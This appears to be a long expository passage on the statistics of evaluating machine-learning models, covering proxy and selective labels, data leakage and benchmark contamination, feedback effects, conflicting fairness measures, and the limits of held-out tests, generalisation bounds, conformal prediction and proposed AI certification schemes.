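The test estimates the expected error E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Ỹ*)], where *Ỹ* is the recorded outcome. The hospital wants to know E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], where *Y* is the true outcome, and testing more patients does not reduce the difference between *Ỹ* and *Y*.

### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference E[*θ̂*] − *θ* between the average of an estimate and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy is biased, and weighing yourself a hundred times won't remove the error. In law and everyday speech, bias means that a group of people systematically fares worse than others.

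Statistical error and unfair treatment of a group can each occur without the other. If a batch of faulty thermometers adds half a degree to every patient's temperature, the model may overestimate risk for all patients without any group faring worse. Now suppose a clinic correctly predicts that patients without a car miss 30% of their appointments and other patients miss 10%. The clinic double-books the slots of patients likely to miss them, so patients without a car who do turn up wait longer. The forecasts contain no statistical error, but poorer patients get worse service because of them.

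### Who is in the data

Statistical bias can begin with the choice of cases. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of New York City's records of people whom the police had stopped, questioned and sometimes searched. A model with equal error rates across groups among the people stopped could still have significantly different error rates across those groups among the city's residents.

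Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of the unarmed people stopped in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, officers stop only people who behave in the ways the model looks for, and the model would flag just 1% of all unarmed residents. In the second, officers stop almost anyone, so the model would also flag about 10% of all unarmed residents. The recorded error rates are equal, but if the city applied the model to everyone, the model would wrongly flag unarmed people ten times as often in the second neighbourhood.

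The way data is collected can also give a model a shortcut. In many collections of chest scans from the Covid pandemic, sick people were more likely to have been scanned lying down and healthy people standing up. Lones (2024) reports in *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* that many models trained on these scans predicted posture well but not Covid.

### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. In a well-known case, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted next year's medical costs, and its users took high costs as a sign of poor health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

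Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, including both their costs and their health.

| Patients with high scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year (top 5% of scores) | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses (at the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began) | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs were about the same for both groups, so a conventional evaluation against the recorded costs would have cleared the model, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty in reaching care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treated them. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent the bias.

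Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Among the patients rated highest, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

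Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but their choices corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that a label combining cost with health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

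A count of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy, because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. The finding is more convincing because laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, showed the same pattern.

### Selective labels

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be seen. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 700, and 665 of those borrowers (95%) repay. Nobody knows how many of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the repayment rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 66.5%, if none of them would have, to 96.5%, if all of them would have.

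The bank now trains a model on the 700 loans and uses it to reassess all 1,000 applicants. The model would approve 650 of the original borrowers, of whom 630 repaid, and 100 of the people the bank turned down. The recorded repayment rate for the model's approvals is 96.9%, but it covers only the 650 who received loans. Among all 750 people the model would approve, the rate could be from 84.0% (630 of 750) to 97.3% (730 of 750).

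Rejected applicants may be worse risks than approved ones with similar forms if the bank's loan officers turned them down for reasons that aren't on the form, such as evasive answers in an interview. In earlier work on lending, Coston and colleagues found that differences between groups in a model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Outcomes are also missing in bail decisions, where courts learn about rearrest only for defendants they release.

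### Test answers in the training data

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available when it makes a real prediction. Most often that information comes from the held-out test cases. The hospital's data would have a leak if the charts listed a drug that doctors give only after a transfer to intensive care. The model could then use the drug to "predict" a transfer that had already happened, for both training and test patients.

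Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that found such errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University covered 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because they come only from fields where someone checked for these errors. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a vast underestimate, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

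Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on civil war prediction themselves. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but all four had leaks. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

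Leakage can account for nearly all of a model's apparent success. Lones describes a group of models for predicting premature birth. Their developers added artificial patients, based on real ones, to their datasets before setting aside the test cases, so the training data contained artificial versions of test patients. When reviewers corrected the order of these steps, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to not much better than chance.

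For language models, researchers call the problem contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions reach the training data. Developers may collect the test files along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts that discuss the answers. Some include test questions on purpose to raise their models' scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out later questions from the same test, in order and with the official solutions, including the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in this way.

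The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while a DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 68.6 is probably too low, because it could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

The same researchers found signs of contamination in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. While solving 9 of 63 tasks, it stated rules that appeared to come from hidden tests rather than its instructions, and its predecessor did so on one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score also fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the researchers altered 89 familiar coding tasks. That drop is weaker evidence because the altered tasks may be harder.

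Singh (2026) measured in *LeakScale* how much a leaked question raises a model's score, which can't be learned just by finding the leak. Singh wrote 2,048 sets of programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh then trained one copy of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, so any difference between the copies on a task was due to having seen its answer. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and by almost as much when Singh reworded the task. Each copy saw its answers dozens of times in training, so these figures can't serve as a standard correction for other benchmarks.

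### Decisions that change later data

A model's predictions can also influence the outcomes on which developers train and test the next model. Child-welfare agencies decide which reports about families to investigate. They want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in, and they often use a second report within six months as a sign of harm. But an investigation can bring help that makes a second report less likely.

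Suppose that among families in a housing crisis, 40% will be reported again if left alone and 10% if the agency investigates and helps. In the past it investigated 90% of them, so the recorded rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. Among families in a custody dispute, 20% will be reported again whatever the agency does. A model trained on the record correctly predicts 13% and 20%, so the agency moves its investigators to the custody disputes, and the rate among families in a housing crisis rises to 40%.

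If the agency retrains the model on the new data, the model will rank those families highest. The agency will help them again, their recorded rate will fall to 10%, and the next model will rank them too low to get help. Each model accurately describes the data it was trained on, but the agency changes the rates by acting on the rankings.

One remedy is to train only on families whom the agency left alone. If *T* = 0 means no investigation and *Y*(0) is the outcome without one, then

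$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T=0].$$

This holds if, among families with the same recorded details *X*, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk. The agency must also have left some families of every kind uninvestigated. If its staff used unrecorded impressions to pick out the safest families and leave them alone, the 40% would be too low for the families they investigated.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models account for this problem. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and job training. Each request described the data and included ten example rows. For requests that gave no hint of the problem, the table shows how often the code used an accepted method for estimating the outcome without intervention.

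| Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, available in September 2026 | 23% | 2% | 78% |

In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. Most of those responses included a warning that the predictions did not estimate risk without intervention.

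When given a plain description of how the decision affects outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions, the newer models used an accepted method in 448 of 450 responses, and the older models did so about half the time. Models that failed without a hint therefore failed to infer an aim the user hadn't stated, since the user had asked them to predict the recorded outcome. This is still a practical danger, because a user who doesn't know about the problem won't mention it.

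Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the job training dataset because it is famous in research on cause and effect, and the models' training data may have included discussions of it. If so, this contamination made the models look better at detecting the problem than they are.

### Nickel's argument about passively collected data

Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that the standard held-out test is invalid for many uses of AI because developers collect the data passively. They take whatever people happen to produce, whereas in active collection they would draw cases at random from everything the model is meant to cover. For example, a film site has ratings only for films that people chose to watch, often because the site recommended them. Similarly, text from the internet covers the facts that people chose to write about.

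The site's ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and nearly all the cells are blank. A held-out test can use only the known ratings. To draw a conclusion about the blank cells, the site must assume something about how tastes work. Nickel allows it to assume that *k* numbers describe each user, *k* numbers describe each film, and the rating is the sum of their products:

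$$r = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_kb_k.$$

With *k* = 2, the numbers might stand for action and romance. Suppose a user has rated only one film, giving a 4 to a film with one unit of each. The user's liking for action and romance could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. The predicted rating for a film with one unit of action and no romance would be 4, 2 or 0, and the record doesn't show which is right. To determine *k* unknown numbers, the site needs at least *k* ratings from that user, for films that also have enough ratings.

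In data from social systems, a few users usually supply most of the ratings. If activity follows a typical power law and the least active users have 8 ratings each, figures that match a dataset of book ratings, the share of users with at least *k* ratings is (8/*k*)<sup>2.38</sup>. A test that needs at least *k* ratings per user could then be valid for at most 59% of users if *k* is 10, 11% if it is 20 and 0.2% if it is 100.

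Nickel illustrated this with MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings. With *k* = 50, he fitted 100 different tables that all matched the known ratings almost exactly. In half of the blank cells, the largest disagreement between tables was more than 77% of the maximum possible. The problem also affected some groups more than others. With *k* = 60, a test could be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

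The theorem treats every table that fits the ratings as equally likely. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems rest on a similar premise, though Nickel applies it only to worlds with some order. The result also depends on *k*. If five numbers were enough to describe anyone's taste, every user in the book example would have enough ratings. But we can't tell from the least active users' ratings whether five is enough for them.

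Nickel accepts that a test is valid for the kinds of cases people produce, so a site can still rely on one if it only wants to predict ratings for films its users would have watched anyway. He also accepts that a test works if the testers draw cases at random from everything they want to cover. For instance, the site could pay users to watch and rate randomly chosen films. Collecting more ratings in the usual way is a very inefficient substitute, because most would come from the same active users.

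### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with a perfectly accurate record, people can disagree about whether a model treats groups fairly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict rearrest. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Its developer replied that a high rating meant about the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that such measures of fairness generally cannot all be equal across groups at once.

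Suppose a share π of a group will be rearrested. The model misses a share *m* of them, so it correctly flags (1 − *m*)π of the group. If a share *v* of all its flags are right, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false flags for each correct one. Dividing the false flags by the share who won't be rearrested, 1 − π, gives the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m).$$

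If *v* and *m* are the same in two groups but π differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false flags or catches nobody. Take two groups of 1,000 people in which 80% of flags are right and the model misses 20% of those who will be rearrested:

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
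| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Won't be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to be flagged.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for probabilities. Suppose a model is calibrated in both groups, and that in each group it gives an average probability of *a* to people who will be rearrested and *b* to those who won't. Because of calibration, the average probability in a group equals its base rate, so π = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*, or

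$$b = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}(1-a).$$

When the two base rates differ, the same *a* and *b* can satisfy this only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly.

One response is to choose the measure by considering whom a mistake would harm. If a flag leads to jail, a false positive harms the person flagged, which is a reason to care most about false-positive rates. If a flag leads to extra medical care, the people harmed are the sick patients the model misses, so miss rates matter more. A doctor who reads a risk score needs it to mean the same thing for every patient, which is a reason to insist on calibration. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration for that kind of reason, but measured it against health instead of medical costs. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* similarly warns against applying standard measures without considering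 how patients differ and how the harm from errors varies.

Others object to any use of error rates as a test of fairness. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that a group's false-positive rate depends on how risk is spread within the group, so the rates can differ even if a court applies the same standard to everyone. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that equal error rates can overlook earlier unfairness. For example, a lender might approve equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay, but fewer disabled people may be able to repay because employers discriminate against them. Kusner and Loftus recommend modelling the causes of such differences, which requires assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

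A more accurate model also reduces the conflict. If 95% of flags were right and the model missed 5% of the people who were later rearrested, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5% and 1.25%, a gap of 3.75 percentage points instead of 15.

The recorded base rates may be wrong. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%, and the court faces a conflict that it would not face if it knew the true rates.

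### Finding bias with and without outside data

How much the hospital or the bank can learn from its own record depends on the source of the bias.

| Source | What the record can show | What outside data could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who is sampled | How many people from each group it includes | A census or random sample, to show who is missing |
| Proxy labels | Very little, if it contains only the proxy | A more direct measure of what matters |
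| Selective labels | How many outcomes are missing, and the range of possible results | Outcomes for people who would normally be refused |
| Leakage | Duplicate cases, and inputs dated after the outcome | New cases collected after training |
| Feedback | Which decisions came before which outcomes, if it includes both | A trial that assigns decisions at random |
| Unequal errors | Error rates for each group, if the outcomes are true | A check on whether errors in the outcomes differ by group |

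Contamination is harder to find than other leaks because outsiders usually can't see a language model's training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review that covered 55 studies and found no consistently reliable detection method. Evaluators can avoid the need for detection by writing new questions, but only until those questions enter the training data too.

If a sample contains too few people from some group, the hospital can reweight the groups as it would for a covariate shift, provided the people sampled from that group resemble those who are missing.

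The simplest remedy for selective labels is to approve a random few of the applicants the bank would have refused, and accept the losses on those who default. If the bank lends to 30 of 300 such applicants, and 24 repay while six default, it can estimate that about 80% of the 300 would have repaid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%.

The bank may be able to avoid that cost if it assigns applications to loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 58 repay, and a lenient one approves 90, of whom 82 repay. The lenient officer's 30 extra loans brought 24 extra repayments, so about 80% of the borrowers whom only the lenient officer would approve repaid. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. The bank still learns nothing about the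 ten applicants in every hundred whom both would refuse.

A biased proxy is easier to find if the data include another measure to compare it with. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares how learnable different outcomes are for each group. Using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, AEquity compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and identified chronic conditions as the outcome that introduced the least bias. It could do so only because the data included chronic conditions.

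Comparing rival models cannot replace such data. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that biases in the data can lead every equally good model to rate the same qualified people as risky. If the hospital trained 50 copies of its alarm, all of them would give patients over 85 a 4% risk. A doctor could discover that the figure should be 8% only by reading the notes of older patients who were never transferred and judging how many had needed intensive care.

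## What statistical guarantees promise

Suppose the hospital has corrected its database, so the recorded outcomes are true. A statistician can then give the hospital a guarantee about the model, meaning a statement that holds with a known probability if certain assumptions are true. Because these guarantees are theorems, they can mislead the hospital only if an assumption is false, if the theorem is about something other than what the hospital wanted to know, or through bad luck, whose probability the theorem limits.

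### The error rate on held-out cases

The 3/*n* rule covers a record without mistakes. For a model that makes some, the standard guarantee is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If *R̂* is the error rate on *n* held-out cases and *R* the expected error, then

$$P\big(|\hat{R}-R|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 patients, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε is 0.0136. If the model is wrong for 5% of those patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's expected error is between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

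Because the inequality holds for any model and any distribution of patients, it gives a conservative margin. A calculation suited to error rates near 5% narrows the margin to about 0.4 percentage points. But the patients must be independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on, and the hospital must have chosen the model before seeing its results.

Developers often break the last condition by using one test set many times. If they test *K* models that they chose in advance, each model is another chance to get a misleading score by luck, so the 2 in the inequality becomes 2*K*. This widens the margin only a little. The margin must widen much more if they decide what to try next by whether the last change improved the score. A thousand of these yes-or-no results could have led them to any of about 2<sup>1000</sup> models, and the margin has to allow for all of them.

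| Models tested on the same 10,000 cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One | 1.4 points |
| 1,000, all chosen before any results | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000, all chosen before any results | 3.0 points |
| 100, each chosen after seeing whether the last one improved the score | 6.0 points |
| 1,000, chosen in the same way | 18.7 points |

The last two margins are worst cases, but a trick that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015 shows that the danger is real. In it, 1,000 models answer by tossing a coin for each of the 10,000 test patients, so each model is right about half the time. If we reverse all the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then let the 1,000 models vote on each patient, the combined model will be right for about 60% of the test patients and about 50% of new ones. A team that keeps every change that raises its test score is doing a milder version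 of this, and it needs a fresh test set to find out how much of the improvement is real.

### Bounds computed from training data

Training is an extreme case of choosing a model by its results, because the algorithm picks one setting of the parameters out of all the possible ones by looking at the data. A guarantee based on the training error must cover every model that training could have produced. It needn't treat them all alike, though. Statisticians can reserve a larger share of the permitted 5% risk for models with short descriptions. If a model takes *C* bits to write down, in a code that they fixed before seeing the data, then with probability 1 − δ

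$$R \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where *m* is the number of independent training cases. The bound holds for all models at once, so it doesn't matter how the developers found theirs.

For a long time, the result was useless for large networks. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. If it trained on a million cases, the formula limits its error rate to a little over 7,400%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Older bounds, which used other measures of complexity, were also vacuous for large networks. These networks still did well on held-out cases, so the bounds were too loose.

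Researchers got around this problem by finding shorter descriptions of the models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but only for models compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted each word-piece as a data point instead of each document. With so much more data, milder compression was enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

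*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures for a bound of this kind. A language model's average log loss on its training text is about 2 per word-piece, and the bound adds about 1.8. Random guessing among 50,000 word-pieces would score about 11. These losses mean that the model typically gives the right word-piece a probability of about 14% in training, the bound guarantees about 2%, and guessing would give 0.002%.

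The guarantee is real but narrow. It applies to a slightly altered copy of the model, with rounded parameters and smoothed probabilities. It limits the average loss on the next word-piece if that word-piece were redrawn and the preceding training text stayed the same. It does not cover whether the text a model writes is true. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers single word-pieces rather than whole passages, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more.

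Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the share of tasks a model gets right, which is closer to what a user wants to know. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and trained it on hundreds of thousands of problems whose answers a program can check. Because the original model is fixed, the description only has to cover what training changed. They first trained a "teacher" with a large, flexible change, and then trained a "student" to imitate it using a change that was on average 14,796 times more compressible. By the formula above, a change of 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, would put the guaranteed share about 7 percentage points below the measured share with 450,000 problems.

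In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. However, the student kept only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model gave vacuous bounds. Zhu and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if the problems in use come from a different distribution and nobody has labelled examples of them.

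Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the method to language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. In one example, they cut the description of a judge's training from 576 bits to 80 by storing a single scale for all its layers instead of one for each. With 10,000 examples, this would reduce the margin from the simple formula from 14 points to about 5, and their own formula gives a smaller one.

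A held-out test on 10,000 examples would have a margin of little more than one percentage point. The training bound is therefore useful mainly when labelled examples are too scarce to keep any back. The bound is valid only if the model being judged, its instructions and the mix of requests stay the same, and if the original judge was fixed independently of the examples. A public benchmark could not provide a valid guarantee if the developers had already trained the original judge on it.

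### Conformal prediction

A different kind of guarantee covers a list of answers. Suppose the hospital has a second model that gives a probability to each of 20 possible causes of a patient's deterioration. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns these probabilities into a list that contains the true cause at least 90% of the time:

1. Set aside 999 patients whose cause is known and whom the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
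2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A cause given 70% scores 0.3, so a high score means that the model was surprised.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, because 90% of 999 + 1 is 900. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every cause that would score 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

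The list contains the true cause exactly when the new patient's score is no higher than the 900th smallest. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 999, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list therefore contains the true cause with probability 900/1,000, and ties can only raise this probability.

"Nothing distinguishes" here means that the data are exchangeable, as in the rainfall example, so their probability doesn't depend on their order. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it often fails in practice. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) lists ways this can happen, including hand-picked calibration cases, an update to the model after calibration, and questions that an adversary chose after seeing the calibration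 set. If only the mix of charts has changed, and the hospital knows by how much, it can restore the guarantee by reweighting the scores.

The coverage is at least 90% for any model, however poor. A poor model gives the true causes low probabilities, so the threshold rises and the lists get longer. Lists that name 15 of the 20 causes are no use to a doctor, even though they include the true cause 90% of the time. The hospital can therefore learn about the quality of its model from the length of the lists, but not from their coverage.

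The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. With 999 cases, the long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. With only 50, Mouzouni calculates about an 11% chance that coverage is below 85%.

More seriously, the guarantee is an average over patients. If the lists contain the true cause for 95% of patients under 85 but only 45% of older ones, and a tenth of patients are older, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the lists miss the true cause for 55% of the older patients. The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply to patients whom a doctor selects based on their lists, such as those with only one cause listed.

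### Why nobody can guarantee 90% for each patient

A doctor would prefer a guarantee that the list has a 90% chance of being right for people with exactly this patient's chart. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved in the early 2010s that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the distribution.

Charts contain measurements so fine that no two patients match, so the calibration data include nobody with this chart. A method that must work for every distribution has to allow for people with this chart being unlike everyone else. For almost every chart, it must therefore list each of the 20 causes, even the implausible ones, at least 90% of the time. The hospital could do as well by ignoring the charts and listing all 20 causes for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest. If the model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's blood pressure, the predicted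 ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a compromise that requires 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, since the missed 1% of patients can't be more than a tenth of any such group. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better, so the lists must be about as long as those for a 99% target.

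The hospital can extend the guarantee to a few groups if it names them in advance and calibrates each one separately. With 99 calibration patients over 85, it would use the 90th smallest of their scores as the threshold, and the 90% guarantee would hold for that group. It could also group patients by cause. If it calibrates on sepsis patients alone, sepsis will be on the list for at least 90% of future sepsis patients. Each group needs its own labelled cases, at least nine for a 90% target and many more for a stable threshold. The figure for over-85s is still an average, so coverage may be below 90% among those with kidney disease.

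### Testing the training method

If the hospital retrains its model every year, it may want a guarantee that its training method will usually produce a good model from data on 10,000 new patients. Yuetian Luo and Rina Foygel Barber (2024) proved in *The Limits of Assumption-Free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this is much harder to get than a guarantee about one finished model. If testers can only run the method and look at the results, no assumption-free test has much power to confirm that the method works well unless they have many times more data than a single training run uses.

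A method may do well with most training sets and badly with some. A hospital with 100,000 records has only ten separate training sets of 10,000. If all ten runs produce good models, the zero-failure calculation still allows up to 26% of runs to produce bad ones. Cross-validation doesn't remove this limit, because it reuses the same patients in different combinations. A method is stable if changing one training case rarely changes the model's predictions by much. Luo and Barber found that assuming stability doesn't help much unless the stability is so strong that every run gives nearly the same model.

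The practical answer is to test each year's model on held-out patients after training. This takes comparatively little effort, and Hoeffding's inequality fully applies to the test.

### Proposals to certify AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 would turn such guarantees into certificates for buyers or regulators. Mouzouni proposes a "reliability level" for any system that answers questions, which a tester can measure without access to the system's parameters. The tester asks each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same and ranks the groups by frequency. On questions with known answers, the tester then checks how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer usually lies. The reliability level is the number of those questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by the number of those questions plus one.

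Across five models it ranged from 66.5%, for GPT-4.1-nano on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 96.8%. These are the results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

| Task | Reliability level | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| General knowledge | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Film recommendations | 75.4% | 68.9% |
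| Programming | 69.9% | 61.4% |

Despite the conformal method, this number is essentially the held-out accuracy of the most frequent answer, as Mouzouni more or less says. The separate conformal guarantee is that, with 90% probability, a list of answers either contains an acceptable one or carries a flag warning that the right answer may be missing. For GPT-4.1, the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of questions in the last three tasks of the table, including every question on which all ten answers agreed. A flag that common gives a user very little information about any one question.

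The 96.8% also depends on the labels, because it comes from a task on which GPT-4.1 marked its own answers without a reference. Where the right answers were known, GPT-4.1 approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it judged. Mouzouni warns that the level describes average performance on questions like the calibration ones, and that a level from a public benchmark doesn't transfer to a hospital or a court. Asking ten times also can't correct a consistent mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more repetitions only make that answer look more certain.

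Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risk to be acceptable but set no numerical limit. In their scheme, a public authority first sets a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then shows by sampling that the system stays within that limit. For a car's emergency braking, the developer would take images of pedestrians, add random glare, scratches or noise, and record the highest confidence that the system gives to a wrong answer. If these figures follow a bell curve, the developer can use the curve to calculate the chance of failure for each image, average these chances over the images, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

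Requiring an authority to state publicly what failure rate it will accept is a good idea, however the rate is measured. Levy and Perl's method of measuring it is less convincing. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but at 99% confidence Hoeffding's inequality requires more than two billion billion images to reduce the margin of error to one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations out on a bell curve, and a sample of ordinary size has no data that far out with which to check whether the curve still fits. The method also starts from images that the system already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses in perfect conditions.

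The braking example is a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, unfairness, a lack of explanations and any input outside the agreed conditions. They also accept that their method can't certify a system whose confidence figures don't follow a bell curve. This often happens when someone adds typing errors to a language model's input.

Wiesbrock tackles the question of which cases to test. For a driverless train, engineers would list the conditions on its route, such as types of track, signals, weather and people nearby, and estimate how often each combination occurs. They would then draw test cases in those proportions. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within *d* with 95% confidence, they need about

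$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 p$$

cases, which comes to 15,400 for a rate near 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 points. If they already have test results from a different mix of conditions, they can reweight those instead.

An explicit list of conditions also lets the engineers set a limit for each group. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may miss at most one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people are equally common, a system that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million roughly meets that limit on average, but it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock would require the system to meet the limit for each group. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it does takes about 300 million cases per group without a miss, so nearly all of them would have to be simulated.

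The result depends on the engineers' estimates of the conditions the train will meet. If fog turns out to be more common than they assumed, they can reweight the results without running another test, but they can't do this for a condition they left off the list.

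## What formal proof can and cannot establish about a learned model

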